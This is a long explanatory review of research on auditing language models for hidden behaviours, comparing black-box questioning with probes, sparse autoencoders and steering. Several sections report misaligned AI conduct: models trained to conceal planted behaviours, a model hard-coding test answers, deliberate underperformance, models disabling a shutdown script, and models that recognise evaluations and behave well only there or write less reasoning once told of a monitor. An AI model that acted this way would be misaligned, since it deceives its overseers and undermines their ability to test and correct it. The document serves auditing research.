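Petri's average was lower, but its results varied by behaviour. In 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, the investigator discovered that a model deferred to mistaken users, compared with 17 runs with chat alone. But it found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 with chat alone.

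### Easier and harder models

The white-box tools helped most on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, where the investigator's success rate averaged 46.9% across the five tools, compared with 40.2% for chat. On transcript-trained models with the same concealment training, the rates were almost equal, at 34.4% and 33.5%. After the stronger concealment training, white-box tools lowered the investigator's average success rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on transcript-trained ones.

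Each of these groups contains 14 models, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out, and the average white-box tool did about as well as chat alone. Honesty steering lowers that average, and the other four tools must have averaged about 3 points above chat. Of those four, activation oracles and the steering derived from prefills did best, while the logit lens and SAEs added little on any group.

The scaffolded tools also succeeded mainly on document-trained models. Scaffolded text completion worked in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% of runs on those with the stronger kind. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies that it worked in only about 31% of runs on transcript-trained models. Document-trained models learned their behaviour from raw text, and this tool has them continue raw text, so it may partly be recovering the invented documents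 they were trained on.

In AuditBench, transcript-trained models with the stronger concealment training were the hardest to audit. The average success rate across conditions was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% for the easiest group. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. For these models, the results provide no good evidence that any tool is worth adding to chat.

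In one case, a document-trained model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a list of SAE features about regulation and government, which led it to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles raised the count to 14, and two of the scaffolded tools, which varied the prompts, raised it to 15.

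By contrast, no white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. In scaffolded sampling of the user's side of the conversation, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how it treated such users. With this method, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on transcripts, both with the weaker concealment training.

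### Why good evidence did not always help

The AuditBench researchers also examined each tool's output without the investigator. In one test, a language model that was given the hidden behaviour judged whether individual outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools did well in such tests but didn't improve the investigator's results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs where investigators had basic text completion, they never tried it. On behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed, investigators with the basic version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Investigators with prefill often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded tools avoid both problems because a single call produces many different prompts.

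Misleading output also drew investigators away from strategies that worked. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they didn't have, and investigators spent their time following these false leads. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those using chat alone. Half of these investigators used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself.

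The last difficulty was turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating. The investigator also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described another model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

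The gap may look larger than it is, because a judge who knows the answer can recognise a clue that an auditor has little reason to notice among hundreds of others. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling the judge to reject clues that an auditor would probably overlook. They also had a language model guess the behaviour from a tool's output without knowing the answer, which is a better test of how useful the output is.

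### Was the comparison fair?

The scaffolded tools had advantages unrelated to being black-box. The 25,000-token limit applied to what the investigator wrote but not to what its tools returned. One short request could therefore bring back 100 answers, while an investigator using chat had to write every question. The separate language model also contributed ideas for prompts, and the investigator could steer it with a hint.

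By contrast, the logit lens, activation oracle and SAE readouts all came from the fixed set of 50 prompts that Zhong and colleagues pointed out. These general questions were unlikely to involve an Anthropic researcher asking for feedback, so the activations may have held no trace of the special treatment. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem when they read activations during refusals.

Comparing the basic black-box tools with the white-box tools is fairer, because neither had a separate model writing prompts, and both did about as well as chat alone. The results are therefore strong evidence that many varied prompts help an investigator, but much weaker evidence that answers contain more information than activations. AuditBench did not test whether the internals add anything once the prompts are good. That would require a condition in which a separate model writes varied prompts and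 the investigator receives the activations they produce.

The scaffolded tools performed best even though the design partly favoured the white-box tools. The researchers filtered the SAE and activation oracle outputs in several stages and tuned them on 12 of the models, and the concealment training put questioning, including prefill, at a disadvantage.

A more capable investigator model might change the ranking. The researchers expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as investigators improve, and Haiku 4.5 was a weak investigator even by 2026 standards. A stronger model might write varied prompts without help, or work out what a list of features implies.

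Shenoy and colleagues reported that their adapter succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, a new record, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. Those figures appear to predate a correction to the benchmark. Its researchers found that many models with the stronger concealment training sometimes continued past their own answer and invented the user's reply. They traced this to faulty training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The best black-box tool now succeeds in 58.0% of runs, so the adapter's lead may have disappeared.

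### How the planting method affects the results

Models trained on documents that describe a behaviour are easier to audit than models trained on transcripts that only give examples of it, partly because they disclose the behaviour more often. An earlier AuditBench post reports that, before any concealment training, document-trained models disclosed it in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with 9% for transcript-trained models.

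Another possible reason is that narrow training leaves traces in activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces in 33 test models, 20 of which had learned false facts from invented documents. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training, and averaged the differences between the two models' activations at the first five tokens. When they translated this average into words or used it for steering, it often revealed the topic of the training. One model that had learned false facts about baking produced words about cookery.

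An investigator agent with this information identified the general topic for 91% of the models after five questions, and for 82% without asking any. The best agent that could only question the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. This is one of the largest advantages for white-box tools in such comparisons, but it depends on how the researchers trained the models. Minder and colleagues think the models had overfitted, because each model's training texts were all about the same subject, so a constant shift in the activations helped to predict all of them. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent scored above 2 out of 5 on average, where 2 means naming the general topic. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

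Cywiński and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft. They trained their secret-word models on a few hundred conversations, with no unrelated data, and the white-box tools looked unrealistically good. They then retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related material, and the results above come from the retrained models.

AuditBench's transcripts were half ordinary conversation, but its documents were all about the fictional assistant. The white-box gains on document-trained models may therefore partly reflect the traces that Minder and colleagues describe. Training on documents helped scaffolded text completion much more than it helped white-box tools, so it doesn't explain why black-box tools performed better overall.

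In *The Model Organism Lottery*, researchers used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits in each of two small models. One habit was mentioning submarines whenever a conversation concerned the military. To separate the effect of the training method from the strength of the habit, they adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. White-box tools still detected the habit much more easily in some models than in others, and no one training method made detection easiest for every habit, tool and model.

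The most realistic way to give a model a habit was to work it into the model's original training data, which often made the habit harder to detect. Habits were harder still to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model's outputs. An auditor who got good results on standard test models could therefore find much less in a model that acquired its behaviour during ordinary training.

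Mixing in unrelated data is only a partial solution. Wang and colleagues added ordinary conversations when they trained models to give biased medical answers, and this made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. The models trained without those conversations had almost no readable traces to remove. Mixing in unrelated data may therefore make activations more realistic in one set of models but only distort the answers in another, which makes questioning a less reliable baseline.

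### Behaviour that neither approach brings out

Sometimes questioning and reading activations both fail. Taylor and colleagues ran an auditing game with models that deliberately underperformed on tests. According to Shenoy and colleagues, ten methods, including prompting and probes, failed to identify those models reliably. With the adapter, the models described such underperformance in 33.0% of responses, but comparable models without the behaviour also did so in 15.8%. This difference is enough to justify further investigation, but not to conclude that a particular model is deliberately underperforming.

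In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test for a suspected behaviour by training a model on blatant examples of it while letting only a small share of the model's trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it generally with less training than a model that doesn't.

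Kane and colleagues planted five behaviours that appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting methods revealed the behaviour no more often in these models than in matched models without it. After training that changed 5% of the parameters, the model with the hidden behaviour scored higher than its match in every pair. Comparing scores after this training also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from their base model, though Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly.

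The researchers obtained a similar result for a behaviour that nobody had planted. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. After training that changed 5% of its parameters, it made such claims at 64% of the level it reached with full training. The same limited training produced no sign of angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs, and an extensive search of prompts had also failed to find either behaviour in the model.

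An auditor using this method doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour or understand the activations, and could in principle carry it out through a provider's fine-tuning service. But to write the training examples, the auditor has to suspect the right behaviour, which AuditBench's investigators often failed to do. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

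## Do internal tools beat simple baselines at classifying, comparing and steering?

Most people who use interpretability tools have an easier job than an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding. Developers usually know what they want to do, such as flag dangerous requests, find out how a new version of a model differs from the last one, or make a model answer in French. Simpler methods exist for all of these tasks, and researchers can score the results, so the tasks are a good test of whether an internal tool is worth the extra effort.

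### Classifying text with SAE features

An ordinary probe, also called a dense probe, uses every coordinate of the activation vector. A sparse probe uses a few SAE features instead. If those features match real concepts, a sparse probe should need fewer examples and pick up fewer accidental patterns.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations at the last token. Each sparse probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all using the raw activations. They measured performance by AUC, the probability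 that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

With so many tasks and SAEs to choose from, some sparse probe will beat the ordinary methods by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. They did this once with sparse probes among the options and once without. The difference in performance on the new data measures how much SAEs add for someone who already has the ordinary methods.

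With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Sparse probes also did not meaningfully improve average performance when there were very few examples or one class was rare. They did no better than logistic regression when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the training examples.

Sparse probes also often performed worse on unfamiliar text. In one task, a single SAE feature identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because the feature responded to the English phrase but not to its French equivalent.

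### How a better baseline removed the advantage

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported that sparse probes did slightly better than dense ones on one dataset. Their sparse probes used each feature's highest activation across all tokens in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a random subset of their tasks, the sparse probe's win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

The dense probes in that comparison still used only the last token, so Kantamneni and colleagues then built one that could also use every token. It learns a vector *v* that measures the property at each token and a vector *q* that determines how much each token counts. A token with activation *x*ₜ gets the weight *a*ₜ = exp(*x*ₜ·*q*) / Σₛ exp(*x*ₛ·*q*), and the score for the text is Σₜ *a*ₜ(*x*ₜ·*v*). If one token out of five scores 6 and the rest score 0, a plain average is 1.2, but a probe that puts 90%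 of the weight on that token gives 5.4.

With this option available, the sparse probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. More than half of their apparent gain had come from using the whole text, which a dense probe can also do. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the project, reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline.

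Other researchers have reported better results for SAEs. Gallifant and colleagues found that classifiers using SAE features outperformed dense ones, but their dense classifiers used only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this choice may not explain the whole disagreement, since the two studies also used different models, data and methods of selecting features.

### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

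In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a practical task where SAEs should have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. They also made harmless prompts that looked dangerous, for example by asking the model only to find synonyms for words in a harmful request.

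A dense linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. When the researchers trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations, its AUC hardly changed on familiar prompts but fell by about 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. Another possible reason is that "harmful intent" isn't a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of features for it.

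The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because Smith and colleagues had used them to clean the data. One of the best SAE features for separating the two classes responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. Without that discovery, the dense probe might have learned to detect question marks. Based on these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of its tools.

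### Probes against prompted classifiers

Dense probes also read a model's activations, so their success against SAEs is not evidence for black-box methods. The black-box alternative is to ask a second language model whether the text is dangerous. This requires no access to the model answering the user, but running a second model on every conversation can double the cost of the service. A probe reuses activations the first model has already computed.

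In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot conversations in which a model's answer could lead to significant harm, such as those about medical care. They trained the probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B, using examples written by GPT-4o. On six other datasets, the probes did about as well as prompted or fine-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the compute. Prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better overall.

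The difference was clearest when false alarms had to be rare. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. Neither is good enough to act on alone. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, in 100,000 conversations the probe would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and the language model would catch 55, but each would also raise 999 false alarms.

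McKenzie and colleagues also trained the probes on some examples from the same collections as the test texts. As few as 32 examples helped noticeably, and with more, the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The prompted models received no such examples, so this shows the value of labelled data as much as that of activations. The test labels also came from GPT-4o, which may have favoured other language models that judge by reading the text.

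Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared probes with prompted language models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as prompted classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and better than one based on the smaller Flash Lite, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Trying eight other prompts did not significantly improve the language models' results. In a comparison that *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) calls preliminary, probes beat three prompted models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, at detecting unsafe text.

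A probe that averages its scores over every token can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt. If 10 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt score 5 for harmfulness and the rest score −1, the average is −0.99 and the prompt looks safe. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest-scoring token or short passage. These did better on long prompts, but none of the team's techniques did much to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts to the probe.

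Both teams got their best results by combining the methods. In the Gemini system, a probe scores every prompt and decides the clear cases, and the language model classifies only the prompts with intermediate scores. One such combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. When the probe sent 8% of prompts to the language model, the error was lower than for any single classifier, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

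For a known property with plenty of labelled examples, the simple baseline may therefore be a white-box tool. But these classifiers mostly identify a text's topic. For example, a probe that detects a request for malware doesn't show how the model will respond.

### Comparing two models

Developers also want to know how a new model differs from an old one, including in ways nobody thought to test. Researchers call this model diffing. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two automated methods. Both start with the two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users.

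The first method uses only language models. A language model describes the differences between each pair of answers, and a program groups similar descriptions. A language model then summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model uses more tables". The method attributes the behaviour to the model that shows it in most of the group's descriptions.

The second method runs all the answers through a third model and uses that model's SAE to record which features are active. It selects the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers, and a language model turns them into hypotheses. Both methods are therefore black-box with respect to the models being compared, but they analyse the text differently.

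Kempf and colleagues wanted hypotheses that generalise, are interesting, and are neither too narrow nor too vague. To measure generalisation, they used a language model to judge each hypothesis on 500 new pairs of answers. A hypothesis's frequency *f* is the share of pairs in which one answer shows the behaviour it describes more strongly than the other, and its accuracy *a* is the share of those pairs in which that answer came from the model the hypothesis predicted. Three language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract it was.

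Earlier work had used the difference in how often the two models showed a behaviour, which equals *f*(2*a* − 1). This has the same form as Grove and Meehl's formula for a clinician's advantage, and it doesn't separate how often a behaviour appears from how reliably it appears in the predicted model. A behaviour scores .05 if it appears in 5% of pairs, always in the predicted model, or if it appears in every pair but in the predicted model only 52.5% of the time.

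The SAE and language-model methods scored similarly on accuracy, frequency and interest. The language-model method produced more abstract hypotheses, and usually a larger share of them held up on the data that had suggested them. Both methods detected that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. The language-model method's hypothesis described using tables to organise information, and raters gave it 3.0 for abstraction. The SAE method's hypothesis described using more pipe and hyphen characters, and got 1.33. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

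Each method also found things that the other missed or described only indirectly.

| Models compared | Found by both | Clear only with language models | Clear only with the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Much shorter answers (68 tokens on average, down from 496); invented facts | Promotion of aggressive growth strategies |
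| Gemma-2-9B before and after training to assume that the user is female | Shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken answers | Invented facts | Changes in where end-of-text markers appear |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable and preview versions | More tables in the preview, a more conversational tone in the stable version | – | More mathematical notation in the preview |

Neither method discovered that the Gemma model assumed its user was female. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model a chance to reveal this assumption, and it never stated it. Cywiński and colleagues had exposed the same kind of secret with prefill, but their auditor knew what to look for. Kempf and colleagues think access to Gemma's internals might have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this.

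Jiang, Sun and colleagues, who developed the SAE method, reached a more favourable conclusion in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They report that the SAE method found larger differences in frequency than methods using only language models, which cost two to eight times as much. For instance, Grok-4's answers clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than those of nine other leading models. The cost advantage is greatest when comparing many models, because the SAE processes each answer only once. The studies disagree partly because Kempf and colleagues improved the language-model baseline, and partly because they scored frequency and accuracy separately.

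### Steering

The simplest way to change a model's behavior is to ask for the change in the prompt. Smith and colleagues cite a comparison by Wu and colleagues of ways to make a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAE features did much worse than either. SAEs also weren't competitive at detecting the concepts, while the simple difference between average activations was among the best methods.

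Steering has since beaten prompting in at least one task. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark by Gurgurov and colleagues that measures how well a method makes Llama-3.1-8B answer in each of 32 languages. The score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, one for using the right language and one for giving a relevant answer. A method with 100% for language and 50% for relevance scores 2 × 100 × 50 / 150, or about 67.

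Asking the model in English to use the target language scored 67.7, and asking in the target language scored 67.3. Steering by adding the difference between average activations for the two languages scored 84.5. The same kind of difference calculated from SAE features scored only 42.3. Information lost in reconstruction can't explain the SAE's poor result, because the researchers added the lost part back. But SAEs were available for only five of the model's layers, so a better layer may not have been tested. The researchers also tuned the layer and strength of the steering, and if they used the test data to do so, the comparison with prompting unfairly favors steering.

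How much steering appears to help depends on the starting prompt. Li and colleagues amplified SAE features related to sentiment while Gemma-2-2B classified sentences as positive or negative, and Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalysed their results. The table gives F1 scores for four prompts.

| Prompt | Without steering | With steering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.3 | 82.5 | 37.2 |
| Second | 68.5 | 83.5 | 15.0 |
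| Third | 80.3 | 86.6 | 6.3 |
| Fourth | 86.4 | 89.4 | 3.0 |

A study that tested only the first prompt would find that steering gains 37 points. Switching to the fourth prompt gains 41 points and needs no access to the model's internals. Steering still adds 3 points to the best prompt, which is a better estimate of its value to someone who has already tried several prompts.

Steering can also harm a model's general performance. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying features related to refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its performance on a range of unrelated tests, even for safe requests. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe newer systems that intervene only when a request seems dangerous. An improvement from such a system may come from better timing rather than from the features it steers.

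### Bias that a simple input test missed

Steering can also be used for measurement. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) used it to look for bias in decisions about credit, university admission, medical diagnosis and criminal trials in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. Their study is the strongest evidence here that an internal tool can reveal something an ordinary black-box test misses.

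In the credit task, a model reads a loan applicant's profile and predicts whether the person is a good or bad risk. For the black-box test, researchers change the stated gender in 1,000 profiles and compare the predicted probability of bad credit. For the white-box test, the profile gives the gender as unknown, and the researchers change how the model represents gender internally. They derive a direction *v* from sentences that express gender stereotypes. At one layer, they replace the activation vector *h* with *h* − ρ*v̂* + λ*v*. The term ρ*v̂* removes whatever the profile already implies about gender, and λ sets a new value between −1 (masculine) and 1 (feminine). They fit a straight line to the model's predictions at different values of λ and use its slope as the bias score.

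For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the stated gender made less than one percentage point of difference, but the slope was −5.1, so a more feminine representation lowered the predicted risk. This might have been an artefact, because editing the activations can produce a state that no real profile would cause. Cyberey and colleagues therefore looked for the same bias with ordinary inputs. They left gender out and inserted first names, using American birth records to find the share of people with each name who were female.

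The bias was larger when the names were more strongly gendered. For Llama-3.1-8B, names given almost entirely to one sex produced a difference of −4.3 points, while a set that also included many less strongly gendered names produced only −0.5. The next table gives the results for all four models, with negative numbers meaning a lower predicted risk for women. The two steering scores come from directions derived from different texts.

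| Model | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 and −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 and −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 and −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 and −2.15 |

The test with names found the bias, which validated the white-box result but also shows that a better black-box test could have found it. An auditor would not have needed steering to think of names, which the researchers had already used to indicate gender and race in their admissions task. The white-box result did provide a reason to keep looking after the obvious test had found almost nothing.

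The sizes of the scores in the table are hard to compare directly because the black-box scores are differences between women and men, while the steering score is the change per unit of λ. The two ends of the λ scale are two units apart, so a slope of −5.1 implies a difference of about 10 points between them, more than twice the difference the names produced.

Names are also an imperfect test, because they can suggest age or ethnicity as well as gender. Cyberey and colleagues measured how much adding names and steering each changed the contribution of other facts, such as credit history, to the model's predictions. Adding names changed these contributions by up to 0.07, where 1 is all the variation in the output, while steering changed them by at most 0.01. So steering may isolate gender better, although names are closer to the inputs the model will receive in use.

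The results for criminal trials are less convincing. Steering towards a Black racial identity raised conviction rates in all four models, but stating that the defendant was Black lowered them by 6 to 15 points. Cyberey and colleagues note that the two steering directions always agreed on the sign for convictions, while black-box tests based on dialect and on stated race sometimes conflicted. That agreement doesn't establish that either direction predicts what the model does with real defendants' statements. The two directions also sometimes differed in size. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, one gave a score of 19.7 and the other 4.6. The study has no equivalent of the name test for these results.

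### Known targets and unknown ones

SAEs were at a disadvantage in detecting harmful requests and making a model answer in French because the researchers knew each concept in advance and could collect examples of it. A dense probe or an average difference can use those examples to find the most useful direction, while an SAE is limited to features it learned without them.

Training a supervised probe requires labelled examples, which researchers can't collect for a concept they haven't thought of. An SAE with tens of thousands of labelled features gives them a list of candidates to check. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe to predict a known property, and including plain activation directions among the options for steering. They find SAEs more attractive for exploration, or when researchers can reuse one set of features for many questions.

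Jiang and colleagues tested this kind of exploration by hiding 10 artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some of the artificial texts were in Croatian and full of emojis, for example, so language and emojis were correlated. Their SAE had about 61,500 labelled features, which form almost 1.9 billion pairs. By searching for features that often occurred together but had unrelated labels, the researchers recovered all the planted patterns. A language model that read the whole collection and listed up to ten correlations found them only some of the time, and its answers changed with the order of the texts. This is good evidence for the SAE, but a stronger baseline could have used a language model to label each text separately and a program to do the counting, at a higher cost.

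The question marks that Smith and colleagues noticed are a real example, and Kantamneni and colleagues found similar ones. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, one SAE feature that separated the two responded mostly to full stops. The AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Another feature helped the researchers find sentences that a standard grammar dataset wrongly labelled as correct.

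In both cases, Kantamneni and colleagues later reached the same conclusion without an SAE. They ran an ordinary logistic-regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. For the grammar dataset, they read the sentences where the probe's predictions differed from the labels. The SAE was still convenient, because its features already had descriptions and could separate several patterns that a single probe would mix together. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, though they might have found them by reading the data.

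## When can a model's own account of its behaviour be trusted?

Direct questions, prefill and written reasoning all rely on the model's own words, so they are informative only to the extent that those words reflect what determines the model's output. In Pando, prefill was the best method when models gave true reasons and worse than no explanation when they gave false ones. Someone investigating an ordinary model doesn't know whether its reasons are true, and its explanations may be faithful for one answer but misleading for the next.

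### How an account can go wrong

A model may not have access to the cause of its own behaviour. When it answers a question about that behaviour, it runs a new computation, which may not use the internal values that produced the behaviour.

A model may give a plausible reason for its behaviour instead of the real one. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models towards particular answers, for instance by showing them example questions whose correct option was always A. The models often followed the bias and then justified the wrong answer using the content of the question, without mentioning the pattern. The bias lowered average accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks by up to 36 percentage points.

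A model can also have the information and withhold it, as AuditBench's models do after their concealment training. Prefill can draw out withheld information, but it doesn't help when the model has no access to the information. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), personally thinks that investigators can usually find a hidden goal if the model is "introspectively aware" of it, for example with prefill or white-box techniques. This view doesn't cover goals that the model can't report.

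A model's written reasoning can omit a cause of its answer even when nobody has trained the model to hide it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

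Finally, an account may be true only of the behaviour the investigator saw. A model that recognises a test and behaves well can explain its good behaviour faithfully, but the explanation doesn't reveal what the model would do outside the test.

### Shutdown resistance and evaluation awareness

In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. The models were working through a series of maths problems on a computer when a notice warned that the machine would soon shut down. Some disabled the shutdown script and carried on. One possible explanation was that they were trying to preserve themselves.

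Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind investigated this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro by reading its reasoning and changing the prompt. The reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused the model. It had been told to finish the problems but also that it would be unable to, and it prioritised finishing them. When the researchers said in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped interfering.

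The model's reasoning supplied the hypothesis, and the edited prompt tested it without anyone having to look at the model's activations. The result rules out a drive for self-preservation strong enough to override a clear instruction, but not a weaker preference for staying on that gives way to one. Whether the model has this weaker preference hardly matters to a developer who wants to stop the behaviour.

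In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, by contrast, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising that it was being evaluated, and it chose the most ethical action to pass. When interpretability researchers subtracted a direction representing this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

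Tests can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises them as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, it misbehaves in 0.8% of them on average, and an auditor who runs 200 tests has a 20% chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

The 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in ordinary use. Steering only partly suppressed the recognition, so the true rate could be higher. But steering may also have changed the model in other ways that raised the measured rate. The comparison also used the same prompts throughout, so it can't show how much misbehaviour more realistic prompts would have revealed.

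Even so, Anthropic had a good reason to use an internal tool here. The suspected cause of Gemini's behaviour was a conflict between two instructions, which anyone could remove by rewriting the prompt. Claude, however, was suspected of behaving well because it recognised the test. To remove that cause by rewriting, an auditor would have to write a test the model can't recognise, and would have no sure way of knowing whether they had succeeded.

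More recent models also consider whether they are being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's measurements of this in several models before their release. According to a Chinese news report on the study, Ifeng Technology's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes of one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

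If a model's reasoning mentions that it is being tested, an investigator at least knows to distrust the result. But the reasoning can also become less useful when the model knows it is being watched. Ifeng Technology reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote markedly less reasoning after they were told about a monitor. So if a model doesn't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that it took the situation to be real.

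### Can models describe and predict themselves?

Researchers can test a model's self-knowledge by giving it a disposition through examples alone, then asking about it. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on data such as risky economic choices, without any text that described the pattern. The models trained on risky choices then described themselves as bold or risk-seeking, and models trained to write insecure code described their code as insecure.

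Some of Betley's models had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is in the prompt. These models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor even when the trigger was absent, but by default they couldn't state the trigger, which an auditor would need to know. AuditBench's transcript-trained models also rarely disclosed their behaviour, so models have this kind of self-knowledge only some of the time.

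A correct self-description might still be a good guess. A model that has just given a cautious answer can describe itself as cautious by rereading the answer, as any other reader could. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues addressed this by comparing a model's predictions about itself with a second model's predictions about it. They trained the first model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained the second on the first model's actual behaviour so that both had the same outside evidence.

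The first model still predicted itself better, which suggests that it used information the behavioural record didn't contain. The advantage appeared on simple tasks, such as predicting one property of a short answer, but Binder and colleagues did not find it on more complex tasks or on tasks unlike those in the training.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Harry Mayne and colleagues, early 2026) measured whether a model's explanations help predict its behaviour. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will answer when some details of the question change, once with the explanation and once without. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 altered questions about subjects such as health, business and ethics.

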